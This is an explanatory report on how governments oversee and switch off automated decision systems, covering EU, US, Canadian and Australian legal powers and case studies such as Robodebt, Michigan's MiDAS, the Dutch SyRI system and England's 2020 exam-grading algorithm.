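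The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". According to the staff email about the missing equations, sent a year earlier, outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box". Experts can indeed check a regression equation if they have it, but the department did not publish information about the classification algorithm until 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed the publication but thought it was unclear whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce people's results.

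In its defence, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and the more than 200,000 from 2024–25, which it had used to change the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This helps explain the claim at another Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. The department had tested the questions on a large scale, but not the final system under the law that made its results binding.

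The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. Its report is strong evidence that the department gave people too little explanation and no way to depart from a bad result. But it does not show whether bad results are rare accidents or a regular product of the formula, or whether letting assessors override the algorithm would reduce them. The good record of overrides at the American veterans' department is encouraging, but staff there mostly applied legal rules to documents rather than judging how much help a frail person needs.

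The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process. The Senate committee examining Support at Home was due to report by 24 November, according to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Our submission to the Support at Home Senate inquiry* (2026).

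The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. Its effect will depend largely on who defines "exceptional". If the formula gives many people slightly too little, none of their cases will be exceptional.

An independent review of the funding and priority algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could ask experienced assessors to assess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithms' results, then follow those people to see who managed to stay at home. They will not be able to rely much on override records, because since November 2025 assessors who disagreed with a home-support level have had no permitted way to record a different one.

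## Who has the legal power to stop a system?

Australia's aged care assessors can't change the home-support level that an algorithm sets for an applicant, and they can't switch off the algorithm. Switching it off would be a larger step than changing one applicant's level, because the government would have to classify every applicant some other way. Several people and institutions usually have some power to stop a system, from the official who uses it to the company that supplies the software.

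### The official at the screen

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including a requirement that people be able to stop them. These systems include many that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits or asylum, or to support police and judges. The Act generally does not cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so a plain decision tree can cut off benefits without triggering any of these duties.

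According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier of a high-risk system must make it possible for the people who oversee the system to override its output and shut it down. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular situation. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button, or a similar procedure, that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

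A safe state is easier to define for a factory robot than for a benefits system. Suppose someone halts the invented ministry's software just before payday. Paying all 10,000 claims would send out 885 improper payments, while paying none would leave 9,115 entitled families without money. Article 14 doesn't specify which outcome is safe, so whoever designs the stop procedure makes a value choice that could matter more than the threshold.

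Article 14 mainly requires that people be able to use these powers, and only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't say who must stop the system or when. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists further duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it can organise its own staff as it chooses. The ministry could let every caseworker stop the system, or only one manager who must first ask the finance director.

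An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that overseers should get guidance on whether, when and how to intervene or stop the system. Such passages help courts interpret the law but do not create duties by themselves.

Someone also has to monitor the system. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said cuts had made human oversight of AI untenable (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency without enough staff may have the authority to stop a system but nobody who would know when to use it.

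### When must an agency stop?

Article 26 also requires the deployer to suspend the system, which stops it for everyone, if the deployer has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the supplier and the regulator without undue delay. The duty belongs to the organisation, and the article doesn't name an official who must carry it out.

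The trigger also leaves room for judgment. The Act uses the definition of risk from EU product law, under which a product presents a risk if its potential harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable given its purpose. The ministry already decided how many wrongful stops were acceptable when it chose its threshold, so it is more likely to suspend the software for malfunctioning than for working as intended.

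Official guidance could clarify the trigger. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26 as well as Article 14 (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, address the earlier question of which systems are high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft makes clear that human involvement does not remove a system from that category. The ministry therefore couldn't escape these duties by having a caseworker approve each result, although it could escape Germany's rule on fully automated decisions that way.

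The Digital Omnibus also delayed the duties themselves, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding on benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and explains that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines. Those bodies published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

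A high-risk system already in use when the rules start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the ministry started using its model on 1 December 2027, Article 14 might not require a stop button for another two years and eight months. Changing the threshold during that time might not count as a significant design change, even if it tripled the number of families who lost their payments.

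### American agencies police themselves

In the United States, the main federal rule is M-25-21, a memo the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the memo kept the Biden administration's requirements for testing before use, written impact assessments, monitoring and human intervention. Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies* also lists training for overseers, remedies or appeals for people affected by decisions, and a duty to stop or pause uses that don't comply.

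Agencies had a year, until early April 2026, to document that they followed these practices. An agency that doesn't follow them must safely discontinue the AI part of its work, though the programme itself continues. A missing safeguard triggers this duty, so a harmless system has to stop if it lacks an impact assessment, but a system that has been through every step can keep running even if many people would consider its threshold too low.

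An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice after concluding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. Small pilot programmes are exempt if the officer certifies them, and the intelligence agencies don't have to follow these practices.

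Agencies themselves also decide which uses are high-impact, and since the deadline at least one central office has encouraged a narrow reading. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reported in August that the federal personnel office thought AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably fell outside the category. This is a defensible reading of "principal basis" if a person really weighs the evidence. But the lack of required safeguards could force an agency to stop a use only if that use is high-impact.

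The memo's weakness is that the same agency runs the system, classifies it, grants the waiver and decides whether it must stop. The budget office can ask for evidence, but it answers to the same president as the agencies. A later administration could also withdraw the memo without asking Congress.

Canada separates these roles more as the stakes rise. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal systems into four levels by how severe and how reversible their effects are. At the third level, the head of the department must approve the system before it operates. At the fourth, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve it. The directive also calls for backup plans at the two highest levels in case the system becomes unavailable. These plans make it easier to stop a system later, although the directive mainly covers what happens before one starts.

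### Ministers and legislatures

A minister can usually tell a department to stop using a tool that the law leaves optional. The minister doesn't need proof of harm, and the order can take effect as soon as staff can carry it out. But a minister can't set aside a system that the law makes binding. To end the aged care algorithm's control over funding levels, for example, Australia's government would have to change the rules that require assessors to accept the algorithm's results.

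A legislature can change those rules for any reason if enough members agree. It can repeal the law behind a system, forbid the agency to spend money on it, or restore the power to override it. Senator Ruston's aged care bill shows that one chamber can approve a change and still be unable to make it law.

Stopping a regulation can be easier than passing a bill. In Australia, either house of Parliament can on its own disallow many of the rules that ministers make, if a member gives notice within 15 sitting days of the government presenting them. Members therefore need to understand what a rule does within that period, which is difficult when important equations are missing from the published text.

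Legislatures can also put an expiry date on the authority for a system, like the one on the OPTN's emergency lung weights. The system then stops unless its supporters find a majority to renew it, so opponents don't need a majority to end it.

### Courts

A court can act only when someone brings a case and shows a breach of the law. Showing that another threshold would be fairer is not enough. If the breach is clear and the harm imminent, a judge can issue a temporary order within days, but a final ruling can take much longer, as it did for the Arkansas residents.

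The scope of a ruling depends on who sued and what they challenged. The first order in Arkansas protected only the residents who had brought the case. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than needed to give the people suing complete relief. If the mother in the invented ministry example sued alone in a US federal court, the judge might restore her payment and leave the software running for the other 9,999 families.

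The ruling left two wider routes open. She could sue on behalf of a class of parents in the same position, or ask the court to set aside the threshold as an unlawful rule. The argument about whether a setting counts as a rule therefore also matters for the second route. If the threshold is a rule, a court may be able to stop the ministry from applying it to anyone. Otherwise, she may have to settle for a correction in her own case.

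### Regulators

The AI Act gives each EU country a market surveillance authority, a regulator that can act without waiting for a lawsuit. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, a regulator that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it finds a breach, it must order the responsible organisation to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the organisation doesn't do enough, the regulator must take provisional measures, such as restricting or prohibiting the system.

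Withdrawing a system keeps it from reaching new customers, while recalling it takes it out of service or disables it for those who already have it. Only a recall would stop software that a ministry had bought years earlier. The limit of 15 working days starts only after an investigation, for which Article 79 sets no deadline.

Other countries' regulators can object to a provisional measure within three months, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 81 Union Safeguard Procedure*, the Commission must then consult both sides and evaluate the measure. This review protects companies from one country's mistake and gives a regulator a reason to build a careful case before it acts.

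Another article lets the regulator demand action on a high-risk system that does harm even if it follows every rule in the Act, so compliance is not a complete defence. The regulator would still have to show an unacceptable risk, and the ministry would argue that the improper payments it caught justified its wrongful stops.

Regulators have had their powers under Article 79 since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. But the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, so until then little in the Act applies to a benefits system apart from the bans, such as the one on social scoring, and some duties to inform people.

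When a ministry uses a system built on a general-purpose language model, and the same company made the model and the system, the Digital Omnibus generally puts that company under the supervision of the EU's AI Office, while a national regulator supervises the ministry. A national regulator that asks the AI Office to act may wait four months to learn whether it will. If a company ignores the AI Office's orders, the office can fine it up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

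Data protection authorities have an older and, for now, more useful power to ban an organisation from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently, under the General Data Protection Regulation. This power applies whether or not the organisation's software counts as AI, and few benefits systems could run without personal data. Italy's authority ordered a temporary halt against ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI took the service offline there for about four weeks. An authority needs a breach of data protection law to impose a ban, so it couldn't ban a system just because its threshold was too harsh.

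### The vendor's switch

The company that supplies a system may be able to stop it faster than anyone in government. Standard terms for online software commonly let the supplier suspend a customer who doesn't pay, creates a security risk or breaks the rules on acceptable use. None of these grounds depends on how well the system treats claimants. Under the AI Act, a supplier that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules will also have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately.

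Vendors also retire old models for commercial reasons. Anthropic, for example, has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly available model. That is plenty for a customer that only has to change a line of code, but an agency has to test the replacement on old cases first. If the results changed enough to need public comment, a consultation as long as the OPTN's in 2021, which lasted 59 days, would take up almost the whole notice period. An automatic update can leave no time at all, because it replaces the version the agency tested while the service appears to run as normal.

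Usage restrictions let a vendor block one use of a service while leaving the rest running. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department clashed over such restrictions. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

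The government argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during military operations. Anthropic replied that it had no remote switch for the models on the department's classified networks. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

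Whether a vendor can shut off a model depends on who runs the computers. A vendor can cut off an agency that uses its model over the internet, but it can't easily disable a copy on the agency's own machines. Running its own copy therefore protects an agency from sudden suspension, but it also makes the agency responsible for updates and repairs.

Agencies can also limit a vendor's power by contract. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a standard AI clause that would have let agencies use a vendor's AI for any lawful government purpose. It issued a clause around the end of September. Some commenters on the proposal were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Even with a good contract, an agency may have to wait for a court to enforce it while the service is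 down.

The table compares these powers as they would apply to a public benefits system.

| Holder | Trigger | Speed | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official at the screen | Own judgement, within the authority the agency gives | Seconds, if someone is watching | One decision by override, or the whole system by stop button |
| Agency head | EU: reason to suspect a risk. US: a missing safeguard without a waiver | Hours or days once the agency accepts that it must act | Whole system |
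| Minister | Own judgement or political pressure | Days if the system is optional, longer if the law requires it | Whole system |
| Legislature | Enough votes, or an expiry date | Usually months or years, but automatic on expiry | Whole system, or one feature of it |
| Court | A lawsuit that shows a breach of the law | Days for a temporary order, months or years for a final ruling | One person, a group or everyone |
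| EU market regulator | Evidence of risk, then usually a breach of the AI Act | Up to 15 working days after finding a breach, with no deadline for the investigation | Whole system if recalled, only new customers if withdrawn |
| EU data protection authority | A breach of data protection law | Days in an urgent case | Any use of personal data that the ban covers |
| Vendor | Breach of contract, security, a legal duty or a commercial decision | Seconds for a suspension, weeks or months for a retirement | One purpose, one agency or every customer |

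## What has happened when governments switched systems off?

Governments have stopped many automated systems, some within days and others after years of harm. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 cases in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand by asking experts in each country for examples and searching news reports and official documents. They then studied 12 in depth and interviewed 23 people. They did most of this work in 2020, so later shutdowns are missing.

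Only 31 of the systems were already in routine use. Officials dropped another 12 during development or after a trial. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, many of them on police use of facial recognition in American cities that may never have used it.

Redden and colleagues recorded every factor that contributed to a cancellation, so the figures add up to far more than 61.

| Factor | Cases |
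|---|---|
| The agency's or politicians' doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

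Doubts about effectiveness were the most common reason for shutdowns, though officials may find it easier to admit that a system worked badly than that it was unfair. Critical media coverage contributed to 17 of the 31 shutdowns of systems already in use, and a government review or legal challenge contributed to 18.

In nine of the 19 cases of legal action, city councils passed bans. Redden and colleagues counted ten legal challenges, of which eight succeeded. This proportion doesn't show how often lawsuits succeed in general, because the collection excludes systems that stayed in use after a lawsuit.

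For the same reason, the 61 cases can't show how often harmful systems keep running. Stopping 61 would be a good record if these countries had 100 harmful systems, but only about 2 per cent of the total if they had 3,000. Few governments publish a full register of their systems, so nobody knows the total. Asking experts and searching the news also finds systems that caused controversy but misses those that an agency quietly retired.

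Not every cancelled system was harmful. Boston's school officials used an algorithm to plan bus routes, hoping to make pick-up times fairer across the city. The American Civil Liberties Union called the effort admirable, but parents, whom officials had not consulted, protested until the city dropped the plan.

Later research has a similar limit. In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Johnson, Moharana and colleagues examined 40 cases in which an organisation abandoned an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. They describe a common process in which people discover the system, diagnose its faults, publicise them and argue with its owner, who eventually decides to retire it. Because every case ended in abandonment, the study helps explain how campaigns succeed but can't be used to estimate how many fail or how many systems nobody discovers.

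### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their tax records. Unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The software spread the total evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income unless they proved otherwise.

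Suppose Maria earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. She earns nothing in the other half, when she claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200. She had no earnings while she was claiming, so she owes nothing. But her $26,000 averages out at $1,000 a fortnight, which would have cut her benefit to

600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = $200.

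The software would calculate that the government had overpaid her by $400 in each of 13 fortnights, and she would get a demand for $5,200. To dispute the debt, she might need payslips from several years earlier.

The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt found that lawyers in the social services department had questioned the legality of averaging in late 2014, before the scheme began. The 2015 Cabinet proposal nevertheless stated that the scheme needed no new law. In 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

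People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won, but this didn't stop the scheme. Terry Carney, a tribunal member who ruled against Robodebt debts in 2017, writes in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023) that the government "gamed" the reviews. It accepted early defeats instead of appealing to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its decisions. It could therefore cancel one person's debt and keep using the method on everyone else. Carney writes that the tribunal corrected only 0.05 per cent of Robodebt debts. He was involved in these events, but the Royal Commission was just as critical of how the department treated tribunal rulings.

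The department also used individual corrections in court. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, it recalculated her debt and found that she owed nothing, which removed much of the reason for a ruling. In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone and conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato. The Federal Court declared that her debt had no lawful basis.

Estimates of the number of people affected depend on who is counted. Ng (2025), in *Technology and Public Law*, puts the number of people with wrong or inflated debts at over 600,000. The judge who approved the first class action settlement counted about 433,000 people against whom the government had unlawfully raised debts totalling at least A$1.76 billion. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

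In 2020 the government agreed to refund that money and pay A$112 million in compensation, without admitting liability. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence of what officials had known, and its 2023 report described the affair as a saga of "venality, incompetence and cowardice". That evidence allowed the victims' lawyers to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A court approved this settlement in June 2026, bringing the government's total cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

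### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency laid off staff and introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Ng explains that its designers programmed it to treat discrepancies in the data as evidence of fraud. For example, if an employer and a claimant reported the same wages for different weeks, the software could find the claimant guilty without any official looking at the case.

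The penalty was four times the amount allegedly taken, so a person whom the software wrongly accused of taking $1,000 was billed $5,000 plus interest. The state could seize tax refunds and wages to collect it. Ng reports that about 1,100 people filed for bankruptcy. The state collected more than $60 million in four years.

Ng puts the error rate at 93 per cent and says the system falsely accused more than 40,000 people. The 93 per cent comes from an early review of about 22,000 of the fraud findings and is not a rate for all unemployment claims. The agency later reviewed about 40,000 findings that the software had made alone and judged 85 per cent of them wrong. It also reviewed about 22,600 in which staff had played some part, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. The comparison is rough because staff may have handled different kinds of cases, but it suggests that human involvement reduced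 errors substantially and still left far too many false accusations.

Sources also differ on when the system stopped. Redden and colleagues say 2015, when the agency gave up fully automated fraud findings under pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit. Ng gives 2017, when the agency promised in a settlement not to use the automated functions without human review. A state law passed that year also required people to make the fraud findings. The later date matters too, because the agency could have switched the functions back on in 2016.

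The settlement required the agency to reverse certain findings and refund the money collected under them. Compensation for the harm took longer because the state argued that people could not sue its agencies for damages for violating their constitutional rights. Michigan's highest court rejected that argument in 2022, and the state settled for $20 million in January 2023. That would be $500 each before legal costs if divided equally among 40,000 people.

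### A court rules on the whole system

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined personal data from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Agencies used it in a few mostly poor neighbourhoods. The government kept the risk model secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt to it.

The data protection authority criticised the plans in 2014, but SyRI went ahead. Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two authors later sued. They challenged the law behind SyRI, so they didn't have to prove that it had wrongly flagged a particular person. That would have been difficult, because residents usually could not know whether SyRI had flagged them.

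In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but objected that nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked, or whether it discriminated against poor people and migrants. The government did not appeal. The ruling stopped the system for everyone at once, but it came more than five years after the authority's criticism. Nobody has published a reliable count of the people whose data the system searched.

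### England's exam grades

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of Covid-19. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate grades for students taking A-levels, the exams most English applicants need for university, and to rank the students in each subject. An algorithm then calculated a spread of grades for each school, mainly from its results in the previous three years, and assigned those grades to students in rank order. If nobody at a school had earned an A in chemistry in those three years, its top chemistry student in 2020 would probably not get one either.

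Ofqual wanted to keep grades in line with earlier years, because teachers' estimates were generous on the whole. The algorithm achieved this, but it disadvantaged strong students at schools with weak records. Private schools did well because they often have small classes, for which the algorithm relied more on teachers' estimates.

A parliamentary committee warned in July that the method might harm disadvantaged students, and a former senior education official wrote to ministers with concerns. Students received their results on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered nearly 40 per cent of the teachers' grades. Students protested outside the education department, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual announced that everyone would get the teacher's grade if it was higher than the algorithm's.

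Some universities had already filled their places. The admissions service estimated that about 15,000 students rejected by their first-choice university now had the grades to get in. The government lifted its limit on student numbers, but some students still had to wait a year. The reversal also replaced one value choice with another. The share of grades at A or above rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two fifths in 2020, which benefited that year's students but made their results harder to compare with other years.

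### Why one took four days and another took years

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | SyRI | Exam grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Pilot in 2015, full scale in 2016 | October 2013 | 2014 | Results issued 13 August 2020 |
| Earliest known warning | Late 2014, from government lawyers | No clear date for an internal warning; federal lawsuit in April 2015 | 2014, from the data protection authority | July 2020 or earlier, from MPs and a former official |
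| Stop | November 2019 | August 2015, made binding in 2017 | February 2020 | 17 August 2020 |
| Who stopped it | The government, while it was losing a court case | The agency, under federal pressure and a lawsuit | A court | The government and the regulator |
| People affected | 433,000 to more than 600,000 | More than 40,000 accused | No reliable count | Students with nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades |
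| Repair | Refunds, then A$112 million and A$475 million in compensation | Some refunds, then $20 million | No general compensation | Higher grades for everyone who qualified, but not always a university place |

The exam algorithm's results all came out on one morning, amid national attention. Schools could compare them with the estimates they had submitted, so the pattern of differences was visible within hours. The students already knew one another and had the support of teachers, parents and newspapers. They could also point to Scotland, which had abandoned a similar method two days before the English results came out.

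Robodebt's errors reached people in separate letters over several years. Someone who got one could easily assume the mistake was their own, and had no way of knowing that thousands of others had the same problem. Journalists and a campaign called Not My Debt gradually connected the cases, but officials withheld from the public the legal advice that would have settled the matter. The Royal Commission also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017.

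Money probably mattered as well. Robodebt and MiDAS brought in revenue for governments that wanted to save, whereas Ofqual gained nothing from a low grade. Ofqual also already had the teachers' estimates, so it could replace the algorithm's grades almost immediately. Four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

The exam reversal was fast, but it was not good oversight. Students stopped the algorithm after it had produced its results, even though experts had warned about it weeks earlier. They succeeded partly because there were many of them and they were easy to sympathise with. Boston's parents were also organised, and they stopped a plan that might have helped families with less influence.

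### Gothenburg's river

Public attention and an obvious mistake may not be enough to undo an algorithm's results. In 2020, the Swedish city of Gothenburg used an algorithm to assign children to schools. The algorithm measured distances in a straight line, although a wide river runs through the city, so some children got places at schools across the river that were close on the map but a long journey away.

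The city's auditors later confirmed that the placements had gone wrong, and hundreds of children were affected. But the courts treated each child's placement as a separate complaint. Parents who appealed could win a different place for their own child, which didn't help children whose parents had missed the deadline or didn't know they could appeal.

Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher and one of the parents, tried to challenge the algorithm as a whole. She lost because the court expected her to prove that the system was unlawful, and the city had disclosed little about how it worked. Most of the placements stood. Moving every child after the school year had begun would have been disruptive, since each new place might have displaced another child. This is a reason to correct any error in the distances before term starts, by rerunning the whole allocation.

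### Australia pauses its benefit cancellations

In a more recent Australian case, the government stopped only part of a system. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises unemployed people who miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job interviews. Repeated failures can cost someone one week's benefit, then two weeks'. Finally, the system can cancel the benefit, and the person then loses four weeks of income and has to apply again.

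Until April 2022, the law required officials to cancel the benefit after the final failure if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so officials had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, for example when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. But nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure without an excuse.

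The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces the mistake to a series of assumptions. Policy staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) thought the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. When the agency that pays benefits asked about the change, DEWR replied that it did not expect any process to change. Later checks could not catch the error because they tested whether the software followed the department's instructions, and those instructions were out of date.

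Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. DEWR received draft advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the first warning. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have acted on the first warning, but thought it certainly should have acted on the draft advice. By waiting, the department chose to "pass the risk of the consequences" to job seekers. The software made 985 unlawful cancellations in about 27 months. At that average rate, the delay accounted for roughly 350 of them.

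DEWR made no public announcement in July. It published a short note in November and told the Ombudsman at about the same time. Despite an order to pause, another 45 people wrongly lost their payments automatically.

The department then found more faults and paused more penalties. The table combines the dates DEWR published and its latest account of what has resumed.

| Penalty | Paused | Status in December 2026 |
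|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for repeated failures | 4 July 2024 | Paused |
| Cancellation for not getting back in touch within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation for leaving a job voluntarily or losing it through misconduct | 5 March 2025 | Paused |
| Reduction for repeated failures | 6 March 2025 | Paused |
| Suspension for refusing work | 5 July 2025 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
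| Cancellation for refusing work | 5 July 2025 | Paused |

Other suspensions continued throughout, and people still had to attend their appointments. DEWR expects the remaining penalties to return in early 2027.

One of the faults, which IT staff had found in April 2020, kept people in the harshest stage of the system for too long. Together with a similar fault, it affected 1,165 people before DEWR fixed both in 2023. The fix caused a third fault, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. In June 2025, the consultancy Deloitte reported that the software had become increasingly unstable and said it could give no assurance about the system's decisions.

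### Who was affected, and who gets paid back

The unlawful cancellations for repeated failures affected 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46 per cent of them, but only 16 per cent of people using the employment service. About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness. The power to make an exception was likely to matter most for these people.

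By December 2025, the government had repaid 604 of them a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each. That is close to the four weeks of benefit they had lost, so it leaves little for the rent arrears or bank charges that a month without income can cause. Anyone who wanted more had to find old records to support a further claim. The Ombudsman judged this unfair because the agencies had made the mistake.

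The number affected by other penalties is probably much larger. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) says in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year under the rules that have now resumed. Some of those cancellations may have been lawful. The Ombudsman also cites a Guardian report of an analysis that put illegal cancellations at more than 300,000.

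In December 2025, the government set aside money for wider compensation. DEWR also promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that human decision-makers would consider each person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment. In October 2026, the department began inviting people to claim compensation and resumed some of the penalties.

In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's head, Duggan (2026), said penalties would resume only once he was satisfied that the software and the decisions would follow the law. Advocates quoted in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) replied that the government had not shown how it had fixed the problems. They have a point about safeguards, because the digital protections for job seekers that Parliament told the department to issue in 2022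 were still a draft more than four years later.

ACOSS, which represents welfare organisations, wants the government to abolish the whole framework. That demand goes beyond fixing the legal fault, because a properly run system could still leave people without income for four weeks. Researchers could use the pause to compare how often people attended appointments and found work before and after the cancellations stopped. If the threat of cancellation made little difference, bringing cancellations back would be hard to justify, even with lawful software.

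### What a stop leaves behind

Switching off a system prevents new decisions but doesn't reverse old ones. If the invented ministry switches off its software in June, the mother still lacks the allowance it withheld in March. Somebody has to find her case, work out what she should have received and pay her. This requires the records the system used, so an agency that deletes them along with the software may make correcting past decisions impossible.

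Money may also come too late. A refund doesn't reverse a bankruptcy, and Ng reports that Michigan's false accusations damaged people's credit records for seven years, which made it harder to rent a home or get a job. Compensation can also cause problems for people on benefits, because it may count as income. Australia's parliament had to pass a law in September 2026 to protect the latest Robodebt payments, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due to receive them.

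The contract may also outlast the system. Indiana hired IBM to automate its welfare applications, and thousands of people lost food stamps, medical cover and other benefits. Redden and colleagues report that IBM still expected the state to keep to the contract, which led to a long and expensive court battle.

Governments usually keep the goal as well. After a system fails, they still want to recover overpayments and catch fraud, and often they should. In 2024, four years after the SyRI ruling, the Dutch senate approved a law allowing certain partnerships of public bodies to pool personal data to detect fraud and organised crime. Opponents had nicknamed the bill "Super SyRI". The law names the partnerships and adds safeguards that SyRI lacked, but people who object to the new data searches will have to bring a new case.
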